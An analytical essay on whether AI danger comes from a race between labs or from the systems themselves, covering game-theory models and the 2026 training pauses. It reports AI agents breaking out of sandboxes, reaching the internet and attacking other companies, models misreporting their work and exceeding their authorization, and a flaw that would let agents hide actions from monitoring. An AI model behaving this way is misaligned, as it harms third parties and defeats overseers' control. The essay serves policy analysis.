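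The difference has two sources. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the other two-thirds falls on its two rivals. This raises its requirement from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 comes from competing for a commercial prize, where a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The common rule lengthens the race from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 5.8%. Gan's lower figure of 4.1% applies only if every lab also has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%.

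Removing the contest first closes 91% of this gap in risk, but removing it after labs have started to count all the danger they create closes only 39%. Gan's figure of 65% is the average of the two. The order matters because, as in the illustration with *k* and *s*, each cause makes the other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

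Gan divides the effect of having several labs between these two causes, and both belong to the race. His figure of 65% therefore doesn't measure how much danger comes from competition and how much from the systems. Comparing his two assumptions about how dangerous full speed would be is more useful for that. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk under a common rule. If it is 25%, racing adds 21 points. The race does more harm when the systems are more dangerous, as the combined reading holds.

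These are outputs of a calibrated model and not measurements of anything. Besides the 18 months and the 75%, Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40%, and he uses this to set how quickly safety research pays off. He chose many of the other inputs himself. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at between 5% and 10%. At such levels his method fails, since below about 11.8% the labs would go faster than he assumes even if there were no prize. (He argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, which is reasonable, but it leaves the right figure open.)

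The most important input is the rate at which safety knowledge grows. If it didn't grow, a month's delay would only add a month of exposure, and Gan notes that labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. His common rule is so effective because he assumes that people learn how to make AI safe while they wait. Yudkowsky could reject that assumption, and therefore the 5.8%, while accepting all the game theory.

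### A lone lab, and controllable systems

The lone-lab test gives different results in different models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab without rivals makes its AI perfectly safe. In Gan's model, setting the number of labs to one removes both effects of the race, and the lab chooses the same pace as under the common rule, taking 69 months and running a 5.8% risk. Most of the danger is gone, as the race reading predicts, but the remaining risk is far higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft.

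*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a very different result. A firm with no rival to reduce its profit has a payoff of 1/(*r* − *gα*) if it paces and 1/(*r* − *α* + *λ*) if it races. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 0.08, pacing is worth 20 and racing 33, so the firm races, and it would pace only if the hazard were above 0.10. Two firms facing the same hazard of 0.08 might pace, because part of what each gains from speed comes at the other's expense, so together they gain less from racing than a lone firm does, and because each can restrain the other.

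In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a lone firm would. But the lone firm may itself go too far, because it stops only when the hazard rate equals the rate at which further development increases its profits. Suppose that its profits grow by 20% a year (compounded continuously) and that the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. The firm stops after 20 years, and by then the chance of disaster is 86%. If it survives, its profits are 55 times what they were, so a firm that cares only about expected profit would take the gamble. If a firm's percentage gain from progress doesn't depend on how advanced its rival is, two firms that observe each other perfectly stop exactly where the lone firm does. In that case, the race adds danger only if the firms are slow to learn what their rival is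 doing or distrust each other.

The models disagree because they assume different gains from speed for a lone lab. Gan's lab receives a fixed reward when it finishes and discounts it by 3% a year, so it has little reason to hurry once no rival can finish first. The lone firms in the other two models earn more with every improvement, even after years without a competitor. Real labs seem to fall in between. They want to beat their rivals, but at least one of OpenAI's testers attributed the company's haste to demand, which a monopolist would also face. None of these labs counts the lives of people outside the company. A public laboratory that did might stop much sooner, so the lone-lab test depends on who owns the lab as well as on how many labs there are.

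The controllable-systems test looks easier. If the hazard is zero in any of these models, labs can race as hard as they like without causing a disaster. This is true by construction, because disaster is the only harm in the models and the hazard is its only cause, so the result does not by itself vindicate the system reading.

Other harms don't depend on uncontrollable systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one much-debated account their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that few wanted. Similarly, if AI could track a nuclear power's submarines and missiles, that power might be tempted to strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race between the United States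 and China: war, being overtaken by the other side, and loss of control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. A race between states would therefore still be quite dangerous even if the systems were controllable. It is harder to find an equivalent danger in a race between labs, unless that race draws states in.

A more realistic version of the test supposes that people can learn to control the systems but need time to do it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a safety threshold that rises almost as fast as the firms can develop. Whether the systems are safe in a race then depends on whether the danger begins suddenly or gradually. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the temptation to race disappears, because firms gain very little by exceeding the safe speed and face the full hazard as soon as they do. If the hazard starts at zero and grows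 with the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however closely the threshold keeps up with development, because the first steps beyond it add almost no risk and each firm takes them.

Competition could also bring about the letter's wider loss of control, over civilization, even if people could still switch the systems off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes scenarios in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will fall behind economically or militarily. Nobody in these scenarios is malicious or incompetent. Each company could take its own decisions back, but it would then lose to the others, and after a while it may have no staff left who know how to make them. The post presents these as stories of failed alignment, so the systems pursue somewhat wrong goals, and the outcome would be less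 frightening with fully aligned systems. But the errors could be small enough for any single company to correct if it had the time. These scenarios are the strongest support for the race reading, because competition is the reason nobody switches the systems off, even though they could at any point.

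## When AI labs have stopped, and what stopped them

A company is "locked in", in much the sense FLI meant, if it could reverse its decisions but would lose to its rivals by doing so. Whether this is true of the AI labs is partly a question of fact. If no lab can stop alone, we would expect none to have done so, and in 2023 none did. But in 2026 two of the leading labs halted some of their own work without waiting for anyone else. How much this counts against FLI's claim depends on what they halted, for how long, and why.

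### Nobody pauses in 2023

The six months FLI had asked for would have run out on 22 September 2023. The day before, The Guardian (2023) published an interview in which Tegmark explained why no lab had paused. He said that many of the corporate leaders he had talked to were privately in favour of a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, and that "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success, pointing to US Senate hearings with tech executives and an AI safety summit that Britain was about to host.

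Tegmark was in a good position to know what executives said in private, but their statements are weak evidence of what they would have done. An executive who tells a campaigner that he would gladly stop if the others did loses nothing by saying so, and nobody can hold him to it unless the others do stop. Aguirre was less charitable in his review a year after the letter, writing that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in infrastructure for still larger models.

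Tegmark's explanation is a stag hunt, in which the leaders would stop if they could trust one another. Aguirre's is that the companies are committed mainly to winning, and such companies might refuse an agreement or break it. The labs may also simply have seen no reason to stop. In 2023 no AI system had broken into another company's network, and the worst harms in the letter had not yet happened. Aguirre came close to this explanation when he complained, accurately as it turned out, that even safety-minded companies meant to keep experimenting until their experiments became "manifestly dangerous", and only then to consider a pause.

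### Promises to stop, and their exceptions

Tegmark also told the Guardian that agreeing on safety standards would "naturally cause the pause". That same week Anthropic published its own standard, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

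Both companies made these promises on their own but included exceptions for competitors, which seems to weaken the promises as evidence against a race. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 version had a similar exception in a footnote, on the ground that Anthropic would add little to a risk a rival was already creating.

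In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge itself. It now promises to hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* takes from Axios. Otherwise, Anthropic sets its own goals and publishes its own grades on them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because one company's pause does not make the world safer while the others keep racing. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which relays his remarks, accepts this reasoning but points out that nobody forced the company to give up its founding promise.

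Kaplan assumes, as Tan's model does, that rivals will go ahead anyway. OpenAI's exception applies once a rival has done something reckless, while Anthropic's applies when a rival is merely close, however careful that rival is. Anthropic's exception is almost the same as Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. With leads as short as they have been since 2024, the exception could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

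### The halts of 2026

The first unilateral pause came within six months, although these documents suggested such pauses would be rare. After OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer.

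By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and it paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. This may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A standard had helped to cause a pause, roughly as Tegmark predicted, but it was OpenAI's own standard, which the company was free to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

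Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, Fortune (2026) reported in August. In mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began keeping track, Fortune (2026) reported in September. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. So OpenAI had paused some of its training without slowing its research, which also helps make the next model more capable.

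OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run until then and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

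*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, over the same summer, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the break-ins by Claude models that it had disclosed in late July. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), specifies that the company halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

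OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. This halt was broader but shorter than the summer one. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

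During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and began training its frontier models without internet access.

On 28 September, while that pause was still on, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) says that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. OpenAI stopped only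 the release and planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Anthropic next delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By the company's own account, the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its parameters) against theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

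UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that, besides delaying one training run, Anthropic postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model. It also reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already reassigned. Anthropic continued research on a smaller scale and will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

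| Halt | What set it off | What stopped | What went on | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; much Astra work | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run; ended with stricter requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | External hacking evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks |
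| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models; tests of its own defences | 11 days; ended with repairs and a block on internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | The October release | Work on the underlying model | Shelved, with no new date announced |
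| Anthropic, from November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of the next model; some launches; full internal use of one model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January or later |

The table leaves out a halt imposed by the US government, which directed Anthropic around the middle of the year to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University examines the episode in an analysis of the company's policy positions. According to The Next Web, the suspension came after Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic was updating both lines of models by the autumn. It also did not mark a settled government policy. President Trump said in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes",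 as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports.

### What rivals did, and what stopping cost

The summer halts at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, seem to have overlapped for some weeks. Nothing suggests that the labs arranged this, and each had its own runaway agents to deal with. The overlap only partly fits the view that labs are in a race, in which a lone pause achieves nothing because the others carry on.

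OpenAI's other rivals gave it no such help in September. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), though it restricted access at first. OpenAI resumed training frontier models the next day, and Anthropic did not announce its delay until November.

The timing of Google's launch is weak evidence of how it responded to OpenAI's September pause, because Google must have trained the model well before the pause and would probably have announced it at about the same time anyway. It matters more whether Google hurried its next training run or shortened its tests because a rival had stopped, but outsiders can't see that. Google also had hardly any time to react, since OpenAI disclosed the pause on the 25th and it ended six days later. None of these halts shows what happens when one lab stays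 stopped for many months and the others pull away, which is what people who hold the race reading worry about.

Both companies stressed how much stopping had set them back. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is also close to the median time that a model has led Epoch's index, which is seven weeks.

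A lab also loses more progress by pausing when development is faster. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a lab that stopped all development for six weeks would lose as much progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before, while its safety researchers would still have only six weeks to work.

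These remarks fit the view that the labs are racing, and so do the short lengths and partial scope of the halts. OpenAI's two general pauses in training total 25 days, about a seventh of what FLI had asked for. But OpenAI restarted each time after repairing particular faults, and a lab with no rivals might also have resumed training once it believed the repairs were done. The competitor exceptions, and Amodei's habit of measuring a delay against the distance to his rivals, are better evidence of pressure from the race than the shortness of the pauses.

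In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley explains why a lab could be very worried and still not stop for long. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, even though going ahead carries a 20% risk of disaster. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and they cannot all be the safest.

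The halts seem to have had more to do with the labs' systems than with changes in competition. In four of the five cases in the table, a lab stopped because one of its systems had misbehaved or turned out to be dangerous, and competition had been just as intense the month before. The labs may have been in the last row of Fudenberg and Koh's table, where a firm benefits from slowing down even if it does so alone. If a lab's agent breaks into other companies, the lab faces lawsuits and angry politicians as well as more remote dangers, so it bears a good part of the harm itself.

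The repairs also suggest that time alone was not enough. OpenAI spent part of the summer strengthening the isolation of its training systems, but 23 days after it restarted the large run, another agent got out through a configuration error. Alignment did not improve steadily either. *Path to Astra* describes a test in which, in 56% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Astra never tried, but the next version, GPT-6.1, was worse than Astra at staying within its authorization. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it blocked internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes a statement in which OpenAI justified the block partly by "the current state of alignment research", which in effect meant that it could not yet rely on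 its models.

### Whether the pauses were what they seemed

A sceptic can explain most of these halts without assuming that anyone was very worried. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after going public in the largest share offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The essay announcing the delay also proposed new legislation. In another analysis, Fudan University treats Anthropic's pause proposals as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and cybersecurity. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have switched its computers to the later stages of training anyway.

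The replies to this suspicion are reasonable but not conclusive. Dearnaley pointed out that moving a large number of researchers from capabilities to safety is costly regardless of the training schedule. Another commenter thought that if such a publicly announced delay were a sham, a whistleblower would expose the chief executive. A company cannot count on investors to welcome a delay, and a one-day rise in its share price can have many causes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and that Anthropic is under pressure to balance its safety values against Wall Street's expectations.

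The sceptical explanation counts against the race reading more than it counts against the labs. If a halt pleases investors, customers or regulators enough to make up for what the lab loses by halting, then the lab gives up little and is not really locked in. Amodei relies on a milder form of this idea in his account of the "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become interested in the practice too. He concedes that a leader that gets the others to improve their practices also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top still far from safe enough.

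Mowshowitz also questions a promise in the essay. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be built safely, or of how he would discover in time that it could not. For someone who holds the system reading, this promise matters most. The halts of 2026 did not test it, since in each the lab expected to keep building more capable models, and OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

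Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this, and OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after the pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until the 23rd. A rival that had stopped alongside it in September and relied on its announcements would have stayed stopped for three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

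## What each reading requires of a coordinated pause

A rival that had relied on those announcements would hesitate to join the next pause. FLI had foreseen the problem in 2023, when it asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable". It also asked that the pause last at least six months and include all the key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

To support this request, FLI quoted OpenAI in the letter (reproduced in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*). OpenAI had written that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and FLI replied that the point had come. But OpenAI had written about slower growth, whereas FLI asked for a halt. People who want to slow AI down still disagree about which is better.

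In a coordinated pause, all the leading labs halt at once, by agreement or by law. Each reading of FLI's sentence leads to a different design for that pause.

| | Race reading | System reading | Combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every lab close enough to take the lead | Anyone who could build the system, even a sole developer | Every lab near the front, and followers too if the pause is long |
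| Whether one lab's pause helps | Hardly, and it may cost a careful lab its lead | Yes, because one lab fewer is building the system | A little, if the lab learns something that others can use |
| How long it lasts | Until common rules are in force | Until people can show that they can control the next system | Until safety research catches up, with a slower pace afterwards |
| What ends it | An enforceable agreement or law | Evidence about the system | Both |
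| What outsiders must verify | That rivals have stopped, and later that they keep the rules | That nobody is building the system, and that people can control it before anybody does | All of these |
| What must differ when training resumes | The labs' incentives | What people know about control | Incentives and knowledge |

On the race reading, a pause has to cover every lab near the front, because if one stays out, it will take the lead and the others will abandon the pause. A lab that is years behind can stay out without doing much harm. On this reading, the pause is useful only for the rules that labs or governments put in place during it. The halt itself makes nothing safer, since the labs could already be careful if they chose to, and they will race again if they resume under the old incentives.

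Those rules have to change what a lab gains by being careless. With the invented payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gained 1 by being careless, whatever its rival did, so any penalty above 1 makes care the better choice. If inspectors catch only half the careless labs, the penalty has to be more than 2. Six months is probably too short to set up such a system. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it hoped that the pause would build the political will for them.

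On the system reading, even a sole developer must stop, and no rule about competition would justify restarting. The pause has to last until somebody can show that people can control the next system, which might take a few months of testing or, if Yudkowsky is right, thirty years. It also has to cover more labs than on the race reading, because a lab that is years behind will reach the dangerous level during a long pause, and a single lab can cause a disaster.

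On the combined reading, a pause needs both new knowledge and new rules. FLI's precedent fits this fairly well. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA because of the possible dangers, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California prohibited certain experiments and set rules for doing the others safely. The precedent is weaker on competition, because the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975 and few of the scientists stood to lose a market by waiting.

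### A date or a condition

In 2025 FLI published another appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64% of people in FLI's polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. These figures need some caution because FLI was campaigning for the proposal it polled on.

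The condition about scientific consensus follows from the system reading. It binds a lab whether or not it has rivals, and it ends the prohibition when people have learned something, however long that takes. Under the 2023 letter, labs could in principle have waited six months, learned nothing and resumed work, although this would have defeated the letter's purpose, since FLI asked for "at least" six months and wanted safety protocols by the end. The condition about public buy-in takes up the letter's complaint about leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It has little to do with either danger and would apply even to a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe.

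The Statement has weaknesses that the letter did not. Scientists disagree about whether the danger exists, so a broad consensus that it has passed may never form. FLI also did not say who would judge when that consensus had been reached. It is also unclear which training runs the prohibition covers. In 2023 FLI set the limit at GPT-4 and suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, so a government enforcing the Statement would have to set a limit well below that amount and defend its choice.

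Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban makes sense if such systems can never be controlled, as Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, but someone who thinks control is a matter of time and research would want a way to lift the ban.

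### Whether a pause lets followers catch up

The most common objection to a pause is that it gives followers time to close the gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could make a race more dangerous. At enmity 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.4 means a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader pauses and a follower halves the gap to 0.2, the risk is 80% when the race resumes.

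FLI's pause would probably have narrowed the gaps between labs, even though it applied to all of them, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Google and Anthropic could have kept training systems up to that level and drawn roughly even with OpenAI. In the model, a lead of zero means certain disaster at any level of enmity above zero. That result is extreme because only a lead makes anyone careful in the model. But it shows a real drawback of a ceiling, which stops the leader at once and the others only when they reach it.

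A pause can still do more good than harm if researchers use it well. In the earlier formula, the chance of disaster is 1 − *k* × *s*, where *k* is the probability that a full safety effort would succeed and *s* is the effort the leader makes. If *k* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, *s* is also 0.4 and the risk is 80%. If the lead falls to 0.2 during the pause, *k* would have to double to 1 just to keep the risk at 80%, and an improvement to 0.8 would leave it at 84%. But if the pause also produced a rule that held every lab to an effort of at least 0.4, raising *k* to 0.8 would lower the risk to 68%, and a rule that secured full effort would lower it to 20%. So, at least in this simple model, a pause may do harm if it adds knowledge without also changing the rules.

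Critics raised other objections in September 2023, in an AI Pause Debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on the most capable models, and would learn less if those models stopped improving. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, and researchers and training runs to move there. She also argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so labs could quickly build much more capable models when it ended, with little chance to correct mistakes between one model and the next.

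Her point about feedback challenges the system reading in particular, because if she is right, waiting doesn't make anyone much better at control. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens on models far more capable than GPT-4, and people learned things from the agents that attacked Hugging Face that they couldn't have learned from any 2023 model. But when the letter came out, researchers had explained at most a few mechanisms in much smaller models, so they had plenty to study without new models. The leap after a pause is a reason to restart slowly, with a limit on how fast training runs can grow, which is close to what OpenAI had originally suggested.

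Within days of publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute replied to a question about other countries that "a six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". This was a reasonable claim at the time. GPT-4 went on to lead Epoch AI's index for about a year, so rivals who kept working through a six-month pause by OpenAI might have closed half the gap, but not all of it.

The reply is weaker today. By Epoch's figures, the median model's lead is about seven weeks, and American models are on average seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American labs stopped for six months and the Chinese labs didn't, most of that gap could disappear. If only one American lab stopped, it could lose the lead in far less time.

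The true loss may be smaller, for two reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Chinese labs also benefit from American advances, which quickly spread to them or which they steal, so they would slow down somewhat if there were fewer advances to copy. Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz says the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier forward by itself, since catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, a follower does the damage just by catching up.

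A pause in training also does nothing about systems that already exist. FLI exempted products on the market, which was sensible when the product was a chatbot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capabilities above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. If the frontier is one year of full-speed development above the threshold, and the threshold rises at half that speed, the pause has to last two years. With an annual hazard of 0.08, the chance of a disaster during those two years is 15%. A six-month pause is long enough only if the frontier is no more than three months of full-speed development above the threshold. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a pause should also restrict how labs use their most capable models, as OpenAI did in September when it stopped both the training of its models and their use of tools.

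### The proposals of 2026

By 2026, people inside the labs were asking for something like what FLI had wanted. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the combined reading, in words close to FLI's. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in a comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race".

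The request itself is cautious. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option would exist if people needed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt this is valuable in itself, because a lab that learns how many of its rivals' senior staff want to be careful has more reason to expect them to be. (In a prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing.)

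*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its training as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting because training would continue, but labs would take enough time to align and safeguard their models.

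Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are a gold mine for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate described a similar idea, the "surgical pause", in which labs save their lead for when they can learn the most from the models.

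The argument holds for research, but it overlooks what the race reading requires of a pause. Writing protocols, setting up regulators and agreeing on inspections do not require a dangerous model to study. If governments had begun that work in 2023, they might have finished it by the summer of 2026. Starting in 2023 would also have been easier, because one lab had a comfortable lead and much less money was at stake.

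His second essay, of 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them. Labs would assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. Except for safety work, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability, which Amodei does not specify, unless safety had improved to match.

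The waiting period suits the race reading because it slows every lab by the same amount, while the capability thresholds suit the system reading because they depend on what people can show about a model. The wait has an advantage over FLI's ceiling because it preserves the gap between leader and follower if each lab's period begins when its own model is ready. But if the law required only models that advance the frontier to wait, a follower could skip the wait and gain up to three months on the leader with each generation.

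Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though Amodei said the company may lengthen it over time. For now, Anthropic wants every lab to wait at least four times as long as it is willing to wait alone. On the race reading, we would expect this from a lab that would like to be more careful but doesn't trust its rivals to be, though a critic could also call it hypocrisy.

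Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, with labs demonstrating adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. This is a strong form of the system reading, and the limits they derive from it would apply even to a lab with no rivals. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

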